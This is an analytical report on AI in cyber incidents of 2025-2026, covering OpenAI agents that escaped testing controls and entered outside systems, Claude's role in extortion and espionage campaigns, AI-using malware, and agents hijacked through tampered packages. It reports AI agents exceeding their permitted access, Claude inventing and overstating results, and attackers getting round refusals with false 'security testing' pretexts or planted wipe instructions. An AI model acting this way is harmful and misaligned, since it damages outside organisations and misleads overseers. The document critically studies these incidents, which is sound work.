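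OpenAI notifies organisations when its models may have got past their security controls, made a service less available or otherwise harmed a website, so its more than 100 notifications are not a count of break-ins. Harm to websites includes what OpenAI calls "agent spam", such as the posts on public wikis. Outlook India reports OpenAI as saying that, in the US Census Bureau's case, models used developer credentials they had found online to retrieve public data. In the case of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, OpenAI found that models had read public information on two websites without using SEC credentials.

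The review also found that agents had sent some of OpenAI's own training and test data to outside services. Most of it did not come from users, but in 53 instances agents had posted user-supplied images to image-hosting sites. The links were not publicly listed, so strangers were unlikely to find them, but anyone with a link could presumably have opened it. By 25 September OpenAI had worked with the hosting companies to remove most of the content and was still removing the rest.

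Outsiders can check only part of this review. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI generally withholds the names of affected organisations when it thinks they need protection, though they may identify themselves. Withholding names protects victims that have not yet fixed their flaws, but readers must rely on OpenAI's anonymised summaries unless an organisation comes forward or, as with the wiki, its website keeps a public record.

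The Medicare timeline shows that OpenAI sometimes knew about incidents well before the people affected did. OpenAI may therefore already have known about an incident when outsiders discovered it and made it public, and it may have identified more organisations than it has notified.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, and alleges that it misled the public about how unsafe its products are. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of poor security, obstructing the state's investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. California wants the court to impose financial penalties and order the company to change its practices.

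According to NPR, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. This figure does not contradict the more than 100 notifications, because a single loss of control could affect several organisations or none.

An allegation is a claim the state says it can prove, and it may not be true. This one is easier to check than most because California attributes the number to OpenAI, and there should be a record of what the company told the state. Even if OpenAI did report that number, "lost control" could mean anything from a harmless sandbox escape to a serious intrusion, and the phrase may be California's rather than OpenAI's.

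TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint alleges unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. If this refers to the Medicare portal, it conflicts with the Australian government's statement that the portal held no individual medical information, but it may refer to a different database.

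OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. The comparison has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems, and Bonta had said in September that his office was examining both companies. But a shared problem can still be worse at one company, and the comparison does not rebut the claim that OpenAI kept testing after its own safeguards had failed.

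If the case goes ahead, California can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. It could ask for the list behind the figure of 80 and the definition OpenAI used to compile it. It could also ask what the employees who visited the wiki in June reported to their managers, and when the security team first learned of the Medicare breach. Sworn answers would be stronger evidence than a company's blog post, because lying under oath is a crime.

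The public might see little of this material, since courts often let companies keep technical and commercial information confidential, and a settlement could end the case before a trial. The court also might not find out why the models acted as they did, because it would only need to decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

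## AI companies' threat reports on malicious users

OpenAI did not want its agent to enter the Medicare portal, but in a misuse case somebody uses an AI system to get that kind of result deliberately. Companies that sell access to AI models are well placed to notice misuse, because an attacker who uses a commercial model has to send requests through an account. OpenAI began publishing reports on such users in February 2024 and had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish similar reports.

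### What a provider can see

A provider can see the prompts, the model's outputs and the account details. If the attacker runs an agent, the results of its tool calls also go back to the model, so the provider may be able to read what a victim's machine returned. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how its investigators work, lists detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information as sources of leads. The investigators then review the activity, try to work out who is behind it and ban the accounts.

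The provider usually can't inspect the victim's systems. It therefore misses whatever the attacker did with other tools, and it may never learn whether the victim paid a ransom. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors seldom use only one platform and may use different AI models at different points in an operation.

Account data can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who attacked European parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a paid AI service. The requests appeared to come from the keys' owners.

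Some providers know more about the victims than others. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on data from Google's Gemini models and on the work of Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for the organisations affected. Microsoft also has its own incident responders, whereas Anthropic says it sees only how people use Claude.

### The extortion campaign GTG-2002

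Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for it. Anthropic labelled the case GTG-2002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's term for an actor that abuses AI. The targets included healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions, government bodies and a defence contractor. The stolen data included social security numbers, bank details and patient information. The criminal threatened to publish the data rather than locking the victims' files, as traditional ransomware does.

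Anthropic says Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. Claude also studied the victims' finances to set the ransoms, and wrote the ransom notes. But some of the strategy came from the criminal, who had given Claude a file of preferred methods and rules for ranking targets.

The report states that the campaign "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a month, but not how many lost data or whether any paid. Its summary mentions ransom demands of more than $500,000, while a later passage gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000. The ransom note and other examples in the report are simulations, so they don't show what Claude actually wrote.

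Anthropic has also described Claude's independence in different ways. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, Anthropic wrote that in this earlier case humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". Both statements can be true, because an agent can carry out every stage of an attack while a person directs it, but they give very different impressions. Anthropic made the second statement in a report that contrasted the case with a more autonomous one.

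### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Anthropic detected the more autonomous campaign in mid-September 2025 and made it public on 13 November. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes attackers who used groups of Claude Code agents against roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

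Anthropic "validated a handful of successful intrusions". The attackers reached internal databases and took credentials and private data, and they apparently passed their access to other teams for longer operations. In its shorter summary, Anthropic attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

According to the full report, Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and had to approve three kinds of step:

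- the move from surveying a target to breaking into it;
- the use of stolen credentials to reach other systems;
- the final choice of which data to take and keep.

The summary estimates that each campaign had perhaps four to six critical decision points. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

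Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Because of the false results, investigators also need to see what the targeted system sent back, not just Claude's output reporting an intrusion. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions, but does not explain how or say whether the victims confirmed them.

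The attackers in both campaigns falsely told Claude they were doing legitimate security testing, so Claude may have cooperated without recognising an attack. The lie is a weaker explanation for its cooperation in the extortion case, since a security tester would have no obvious reason to demand a ransom.

### What the espionage report leaves out

Outsiders can check little of Anthropic's account. The report lists no indicators of compromise, so a company could not use it to search its own records for signs that it was one of the 30 targets. It names no victims and presents no evidence for the attribution to China. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, mentions researchers who urged caution because of the limited independent validation.

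Some of these omissions are reasonable. Naming a victim could harm it, and Anthropic says it shared information with affected organisations, authorities and industry partners. The attackers also relied mostly on common open-source tools, which leave fewer distinctive traces than custom malware. However, a company can often publish an attacker's network addresses without identifying a victim. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators of this kind for several other groups, so the objection is weaker for newer cases but still applies to GTG-1002.

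The figure of 80% to 90% is harder to defend. Anthropic says it based the figure on the operation's tempo, request volume and patterns of activity, but it does not define a unit of work. The report's two worked examples give a higher figure. In the second, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. If the shortest times are paired with each other, and the longest likewise, Claude's share of the time in both examples is about 95%. Anthropic may have measured something other than time, or included work that the examples leave out.

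The speed of the requests is good evidence that nobody typed them by hand. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its figure from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is still too fast for a person to keep up with.

The attack's speed is weaker evidence that Claude decided what to do next, because the attackers had built software that divided the attack into tasks, recorded progress and moved the operation between phases. Some of Claude's apparent independence may therefore have been ordinary automation designed by people.

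Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how the campaign is presented. It argues in the report that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial for defence, and it advises security teams to experiment with AI. The claim that Claude can do the work of a team of experienced hackers is both a warning and an advertisement for Claude. But Anthropic gains little from admitting that spies used Claude or that Claude invented results, so its commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the percentage than to doubt that the campaign happened.

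Anthropic's later publications repeat the case without confirming it independently. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who all work on the subject for Anthropic, gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100 on a risk scale that Anthropic had designed, and wrote that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The September 2026 report refers to a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign, which sounds less certain than the earlier "high confidence", but it offers no new evidence about who was responsible.

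A Russian espionage case in the September report has better outside support. Anthropic says a group it calls GTG-20006 used compromised hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach guests' devices, a method Microsoft had described in a July report. Anthropic also says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Microsoft's report provides a second account of part of the operation, though it does not verify everything Claude did.

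### Steps and decisions

Even an accurate count of the AI's steps would not measure how much of the attack it controlled. Suppose a criminal and an AI agent steal files from a company in 100 steps.

| Work | Steps | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the company's machines one by one | 60 | Agent |
| Sorting files | 20 | Agent |
| Writing up the results | 10 | Agent |
| Setting tasks, checking results and giving approval | 10 | Criminal |

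The agent did 90% of the steps but made 20% of the decisions that mattered, if a decision matters when a different choice would have changed who suffered harm or how much. The criminal made four of these five decisions: which company to attack, whether to break in, whether to use an employee's stolen password and whether to demand money. The agent chose which files to take.

Another criminal could reverse these proportions by letting an agent choose the victim, plan and ransom, then typing most of the commands by hand.

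The agent's share of the steps also depends on what counts as a step. If its 60 checks count as one scan, the agent did 31 of 41 steps, or about 76%.

Anthropic's figure of 80% to 90% for GTG-1002 describes tactical work, not Claude's share of the important decisions, so it is closer to the first kind of claim. People chose the targets and approved the break-ins, but Claude also made some of the important decisions. It identified which systems and data were valuable, and it presented the options that people saw when they approved its plans. An operator who approved every plan after two minutes of review would have less influence than the word "approval" suggests. The report does not say how often the operators refused or changed a plan.

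Anthropic's September report uses the term "uplift" for what AI adds to an operation. The company's investigators look for uplift in speed, scale and depth, but they have to estimate it because they can't observe the same operation without AI.

The best evidence that Claude played a material role in GTG-1002 is that it worked against several targets at once and adapted to what it found in each. A state-sponsored group might have had enough people to do this without AI, but using Claude would still have freed them for other work. This argument does not depend on the 80% to 90% figure.

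### From faster attacks to delegated ones

Between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, the companies' reports increasingly described AI as carrying out attacks, though some companies' reports changed more than others.

In October 2025, OpenAI described threat actors who fitted AI into their existing methods "rather than building new workflows around AI". Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) describes criminals who used AI to develop malware faster and to make phishing (deceptive messages that get people to reveal credentials or open malicious files) more efficient. In November, however, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported a "new operational phase", in which attackers used malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running.

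That change was less sudden than it sounded, because Google's February 2026 tracker, covering the last quarter of 2025, again emphasised how AI made attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. By May, Google described the "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers.

Google also announced its first discovery of a zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that has no fix yet. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google's discovery may have prevented this. However, a person can use an AI-written exploit without an agent running any part of the attack.

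OpenAI's position changed the least. Its February 2026 report still describes AI as one tool among others, such as websites and social media accounts. The report's case studies cover scams, covert influence operations and one case of "virtual targeting", so they provide little evidence of how attackers use agents to break into networks.

Microsoft's annual report of October 2026 calls AI a "force multiplier for malicious activity" (Microsoft, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* quotes Microsoft's researchers as saying that "none of these represent new attack methods", although attacks have grown in speed and scale. They also think threat actors are starting to move to fully autonomous attacks. Their example is JadePuffer, a July 2026 campaign for which the evidence comes from outside the AI companies. The campaign happened just after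 the report's main period, July 2025 to June 2026.

Microsoft's report also includes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took control of an entire simulated company network, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). The network had no defenders, and the result shows the models' capabilities rather than actual use by attackers.

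Microsoft also found that 23% of the intrusions its responders investigated began with phishing, up from 7% a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine says generative AI is probably part of the reason. But the share of incidents Microsoft attributed to social engineering overall fell from 15% to 7% in the same period, and AI should have helped attackers with that too. Neither figure measures how many attackers used AI.

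Anthropic makes the strongest claim about AI's role, stating in its September 2026 report that AI directly executed or coordinated attacks in most of the operations described. In one case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected sign-in tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

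But Anthropic reports that people kept control of what mattered most to them, such as choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they found. None of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. Several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step, so more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful. In the Russian espionage case, people made the individual targeting decisions when Claude acted on victims' networks, and the group still took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

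Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. Guru and colleagues studied a broader group of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, usually malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

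This suggests that most of these users wanted help preparing attacks, even though 80% of them used Claude Code, which can act as an agent. The sample is selective because it includes only accounts with enough detail for the researchers to classify their techniques.

Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. They also found more requests for work inside networks attackers had already breached. This supports Anthropic's claim that attackers are delegating more of their operations, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

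## Misuse reconstructed from malware, victims' systems and attackers' servers

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts covers what those users asked Claude to do, but seldom what happened to the people they attacked. Security companies and government response teams start instead with malicious files, a victim's logs or a server that the attacker used. Such a server can hold target lists, stolen data and logs from several companies' models, a combination that no single provider would see. It may lack data the attacker deleted, details of the attacker's accounts and requests that a model refused.

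One investigation from 2026 shows both gaps. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found settings for four AI coding tools on an attacker's server, but no chat logs from OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI partly filled this gap by telling Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. OpenAI's records would not have covered the attacker's work with Chinese models, or the data the attacker stole by hand.

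### Malware that queries a model while running

LameHug is malware that obtained commands from a language model once it was on the victim's computer, whereas ordinary malware contains the commands it will run. Ukraine's government computer emergency team (CERT-UA) described it in July 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), CERT-UA found it after receiving reports on 10 July of suspicious emails to executive government authorities. The senders used compromised accounts and posed as ministry officials.

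MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' tools and methods, describes a data stealer that generates its commands "dynamically" and "in real time". This makes the malware sound more independent than it was. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that it used Qwen 2.5-Coder, an openly available model that it reached through Hugging Face, to turn fixed descriptions of tasks into commands. The malware's authors had therefore chosen the tasks in advance. They could have written the commands into the program and probably collected the same data, so the model's contribution was small. On this description LameHug was not an agent, because the model did not decide what to do next. (Some poisoned software packages have instead used agents that victims had already installed, which is a form of hijacking.)

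CERT-UA linked the campaign to APT28, a Russian state hacking group, with only moderate confidence. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025), a note by a London law firm, points out that CERT-UA gave no reasons. MITRE's entry repeats the attribution but omits the confidence level. It also lists PROMPTSTEAL as another name for LameHug, so a count of AI malware by name would include the same program twice.

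The emails are good evidence that somebody attacked Ukrainian authorities, but they do not show how many officials opened the attachment or what the malware took.

### PromptLock

An investigator who has only a file may not be able to tell whether anyone has used it. In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET had found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. ESET (2025) reported that PromptLock could copy and encrypt data, and that a function for destroying data seemed unfinished.

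PromptLock turned out to be a prototype from New York University. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, a statement from the university's engineering school, says that doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues built it to show that language models could carry out a complete attack. They had uploaded it during routine testing without clearly marking it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, and it did not work outside the laboratory.

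iTnews also reports that ESET took the files for working ransomware made by malicious actors. In fact, ESET had been more careful. Its researchers told CyberScoop at the time that the code looked unfinished or like a proof of concept, and that they knew only that a user in the United States had uploaded it.

ESET learned where PromptLock came from when the researchers who made it contacted the company. Otherwise, people might still consider it an early criminal experiment. In an update on 3 September, ESET maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is defensible as a description of the technology, but PromptLock is not a case of misuse, because nobody used it against a victim. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) also notes that it caused no actual harm.

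### The FortiGate intrusions

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking attacker, or a very small group, compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Many organisations place these firewalls between their networks and the internet. Amazon's investigation could draw on attack plans, source code and victims' data that the attacker had left on a publicly accessible server.

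The devices held passwords and information about the networks behind them. In several organisations, the attacker also copied the complete database of account credentials. The attacker targeted backup servers too, which can be a step towards deploying ransomware, but Amazon reports no ransomware attack. Amazon does not name the victims, so readers cannot check the losses with them. According to CyberInsider, the security company Hunt.io identified one victim as an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region.

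The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and produce reports. In one case, the attacker gave a model a victim's full network layout and working passwords, and asked how to reach more systems. According to Cyber Security News, a separate analysis by Cyber and Ramen found that the attacker used DeepSeek's model for planning and Claude to assess weaknesses. Amazon's account mostly describes a person who relied on AI at every stage, rather than an agent that ran the attack.

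Amazon rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The AI produced technically accurate instructions, but the attacker struggled when a network differed from the plan and usually moved on to an easier target. The attacker's notes record repeated failures and describe one victim's main systems as well protected.

### The Mexican government breaches

In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, reported that someone had used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican public bodies. Its researchers had found the attacker's conversations with Claude in publicly accessible material. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the alleged victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments and Monterrey's water utility. Gambit announced $61 million in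 funding on the same day as the report, so it had a reason to want publicity.

Gambit published a fuller report in April. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) quotes its list of losses, including 195 million identities and tax records, 15.5 million vehicle registrations and 3.6 million records of property owners. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the 195 million figure cannot be a count of living residents. A tax register may also contain companies, old entries and duplicates. SOCRadar, a security company that summarised the report, adds that the exposed data reportedly included details about victims of domestic violence.

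Some of the alleged victims deny the breach. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco's state government said that only federal networks had been affected. This contradicts Gambit's account of Jalisco, but not its account of the federal agencies. SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the claims.

An organisation that has found no breach may have missed one, as happened at two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered. But Gambit's evidence comes from the attacker's side, and records about voters or taxpayers could have come from somewhere other than the agency responsible for them. An agency could help establish whether it was breached by comparing a sample of the recovered records with its own and publishing the result.

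Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, banned the accounts and confirmed that the user had got past Claude's safeguards. This supports the account of how the attacker used Claude, but does not confirm the number of stolen records. The industrial security company Dragos separately examined more than 350 recovered files and concluded in *AI in the Breach* that the attacker had seriously compromised the water utility's office network.

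Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) also analyses material from the attacker's infrastructure. Several companies can correct each other's interpretations of such material, but they cannot fill gaps in it. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) counts the whole case as realised harm despite the denials. That classification is reasonable for the water utility, but the breach of the electoral institute remains disputed.

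Gambit attributes about 75% of the remote hacking activity to Claude. The attackers sent more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands, or roughly five per prompt, so Claude often took several steps for each instruction. Gambit's figure has a clearer basis than Anthropic's estimate for the GTG-1002 espionage campaign because Gambit could count commands in the logs, but neither figure measures who made the important decisions.

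The attack on the water utility provides better evidence of Claude's influence. According to Dragos, the attacker had not previously aimed to reach industrial equipment. Claude identified a server connected to such equipment, classified the server as a valuable target and looked for a way in. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the systems that control the water supply.

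OpenAI said that its tools had refused the attackers' attempts to break its rules. Read alone, that statement suggests that its models contributed nothing to the attack. But Gambit found in the recovered files that the attackers had used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to produce 2,597 reports on data from 305 internal servers. Both accounts could be true if the model refused openly hostile requests but summarised documents that showed no obvious sign of being stolen.

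### Hermes and DeepSeek

The attacker whose server Unit 42 examined, a Chinese-speaking security researcher based in Zhuhai, gave an AI agent more freedom. The agent was Hermes, which is open-source and can run on different companies' models. The attacker ran it on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and sent it instructions through the messaging service Telegram.

Unit 42 recovered one session from 7 May 2026, in which it found an initial task and no further instructions. The agent looked for installations of one software product, tried to break in and failed. It judged the product a poor target, compared ten families of products and switched to one that was more widely used. It then checked about 40 systems in China, found three that ran vulnerable versions and failed to break into any of them.

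All the confirmed damage came from manual attacks. The attacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. One government body in Malaysia was a target for several days. Unit 42 does not name the victims or report whether they confirmed its findings. The attacker had deleted a list of further targets, so the actual damage may be greater.

Unit 42 concludes that autonomous attacks are "operationally viable" and that the agent failed by a narrow margin. The session shows that an agent could abandon one target and choose another without help. But the agent did not break into anything, so its method remains unproven. Unit 42 argues, plausibly, that targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable, but the agent searched for such targets and found none. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks.

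When the attacker told the agent to start a file server, it made the attacker's whole home folder public, including passwords for AI services, target lists and the agent's own logs. Unit 42 discovered the campaign because of this exposure.

A different attacker used Hermes against Thailand's Ministry of Finance in July 2026, according to *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026). The attacker had reached several internal systems. The agent, running without approval prompts, searched them and listed files that included personnel records dating back to 2012. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had copied these files out of the network. Thai cybersecurity authorities acknowledged the researchers' warning the day they received it, but this acknowledgement did not confirm the breach.

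Hunt.io and Diachenko write that Hermes largely drove the attack, but their evidence for this is limited. They describe in detail only five agent logs among the 585 recovered files, and these logs cover searches for weaknesses and lists of files. The attacker could have done much of the remaining work by hand.

### Signs of machine-written code

Amazon also inferred the use of AI from the FortiGate attacker's code. It found empty documentation, comments that only repeated function names, and more attention to formatting than to what the program did. The code worked for its immediate purpose but failed in unusual situations. Amazon calls these features "clear indicators" of AI assistance, and the AI-generated plans on the same server support its conclusion.

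Without those plans, the style of the code would be weak evidence that a model wrote it. Inexperienced programmers also write redundant comments and fragile programs, and an attacker can edit a model's code to remove the signs. Even if a model did write the code, a person may have run every command by hand.

The requests that malware such as LameHug sends to a model are direct evidence that it used AI, but not that the model made decisions. Session logs are much better evidence of an agent because they record its actions, the results and what it did next.

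Traces of an agent can also come from innocent users. Hermes saves its results under predictable names, and Hunt.io found 575 matches when it searched exposed servers for those names. Hermes is among the most widely used agents of its kind, so many of the matches may come from innocent users who left their files public.

### More targets or deeper access

Attackers' servers often contain long lists of potential targets, which are easy to mistake for lists of victims. The table includes a campaign by UAT-10147, a Chinese-speaking attacker. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, also studied this attacker through an exposed server.

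| Campaign | Largest figure | What the figure counts | Confirmed or reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate | More than 2,500 devices in 106 countries | Devices that the attacker's tools processed, according to Cyber Security News | More than 600 compromised devices |
| Hermes and DeepSeek | 647,017 installations worldwide | Exposed systems running the software that the agent chose | None by the agent; three organisations and 11 systems by hand |
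| UAT-10147 | About 170,000 web addresses | Entries in a target list | Affected servers in five countries |

The FortiGate campaign is the best evidence that AI can help a weak attacker reach more victims. Amazon believes a campaign of this scale would previously have required a larger and more skilled team. The number of devices alone does not prove this, because criminals automated attacks on poorly protected devices long before they had language models. In 2016, for example, the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of such devices.

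After getting past the firewalls, the attacker copied the credential databases of several organisations, despite being unable to repair a failed attack. Losing every account's credentials is serious for an organisation, even though Amazon describes the attacker's work inside victims' networks as shallow.

The Mexican attackers apparently got further into their victims' networks, but their skill is unknown, so Claude may have let beginners do the work of experts or saved capable hackers some time. Dragos found that the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, and that Claude supplied enough of it to find them within hours of getting access to the office network, but not enough to break into them. Dragos also found that the attack relied on known techniques, which Claude helped the attacker apply faster.

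The Hermes and DeepSeek case comes closest to a direct comparison, because the same person attacked some targets with an agent and others by hand. Only the manual attacks succeeded. The manual and agent attacks targeted different software, so this does not prove that the agent was less capable, but in this case using it did not give the attacker more victims or deeper access.

### The attackers who leave records

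Investigators learned about the FortiGate, Mexican, Thai and DeepSeek campaigns from material the attackers had left publicly accessible. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026) describes another exposed server, from a campaign against government and financial systems in four countries. More careful attackers leave less evidence, so these cases may make attackers who use AI look less competent than they generally are. An AI company might still notice a careful attacker who uses its service. But if the attacker ran an open model on private hardware and deleted the logs, neither AI companies nor outside investigators would have much evidence.

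Recovered files also don't show what happened after they were collected. The Thai intrusion still appeared to be under way when the researchers copied the server's contents, so the attacker may have stolen data later. An agent's logs can also contain exaggerated claims about what an attack achieved, as Claude's reports did in the GTG-1002 campaign.

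## Attackers who take over other people's agents

The attackers in the Mexican and Thai cases used AI tools they had set up themselves. Other attackers have hijacked agents that their victims already owned. In a hijacking, the agent deletes files or sends out data, though its owner intends no harm. The attacker does intend harm, so the incident is not an accident, but calling it misuse would suggest that the agent's own user was to blame.

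A hijacked agent acts with the permissions its owner gave it, so its commands can look like the owner's in the logs. To prove a hijacking, investigators have to find the attacker's instructions and show that the agent received and acted on them.

Most of the hijacking attempts that left traces in real systems began with altered software. Programmers rely on packages of ready-made code downloaded from public registries such as npm. An attacker who obtains a publisher's credentials can release an altered version of a package through the same registry, where users download it as usual.

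### The Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is AWS's coding assistant, available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. On 13 July 2025, someone added instructions for the assistant to the extension's public source code, and Amazon released them in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. The instructions were to delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to the first report of the case, 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*.

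The attempt failed. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to a syntax error in the added code and says that the code changed nothing in any customer's systems. Tenable's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-8217*, adds that the code did run when the extension started, but the error stopped it from passing the instructions to the agent.

SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) gives a total of more than 964,000 installations, but this covers every version since the extension first appeared. AWS's bulletin does not give the number of installations for version 1.84.0.

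The source code was public, so outsiders could check part of AWS's account of the incident. Zenity Labs, a security research group, reconstructed the timeline from the public record of changes. Only AWS and its customers could check whether anybody lost data, but there is little reason to doubt AWS on this point because the code could not reach the agent.

The attacker told 404 Media that the code was defective on purpose, as a warning, and that the aim was to see whether Amazon would admit to poor security. The error is also consistent with a mistake, which the attacker would have had good reason to present as deliberate. The attacker also claimed to have had enough access to do much more damage, which is plausible because Amazon released the change without noticing it.

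### The Nx packages

The attack on Nx, a set of tools for building software, did far more harm. Strumpflohner (2025) reports in *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, that on 26 August 2025 attackers used a stolen credential to publish altered versions of several Nx packages, which stayed on npm for four hours. People normally install Nx about six million times a week, but Strumpflohner does not estimate how many people installed the altered versions.

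The added code searched each computer for passwords and access tokens and posted them in a public folder under the victim's own GitHub account. It also looked for AI coding tools on the computer (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) and prompted them to search for files that might contain secrets. The malware started these tools and gave them the task directly, as the owner would, whereas ordinary prompt injection hides instructions in something the agent is reading.

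The cloud security company Wiz collected data on more than a thousand of the cases. Its *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed, and that the leaked data included over 2,000 different secrets that researchers verified. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of them belonging to organisations. The evidence is unusually good because the stolen material was public until GitHub took it down.

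The victims' agents contributed little to these losses. Wiz followed the attempts step by step:

- About half of the victims had one of the three AI tools installed, and some of these tools did not work because of missing credit or faulty settings.
- Claude refused in almost a quarter of its interactions.
- Default limits on which folders Gemini could open stopped almost a quarter of its searches.
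- Many of the remaining searches covered only Nx's own folder and found 14 or 15 harmless files.

The AI tools helped take data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files taken this way. If that number is comparable with the total of over 2,000, the agents accounted for less than 5% of the exposed secrets. The malware took most of the secrets with ordinary code, so the attack would have been nearly as damaging on computers without any AI tools.

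The attackers rewrote their instructions during the four hours. One version described the search as authorised security testing, and Wiz links that wording to refusals. Claude had cooperated with attackers who used a similar pretext in the extortion and espionage campaigns that Anthropic reported, so the pretext works only some of the time.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an unnamed company that suffered much more than a leak. An employee's code editor installed the malware through an Nx plugin, and within 72 hours an intruder had full control of the company's cloud systems. The intruder took files, shut down live servers and databases, and published the company's internal code. Google's Mandiant investigated the breach.

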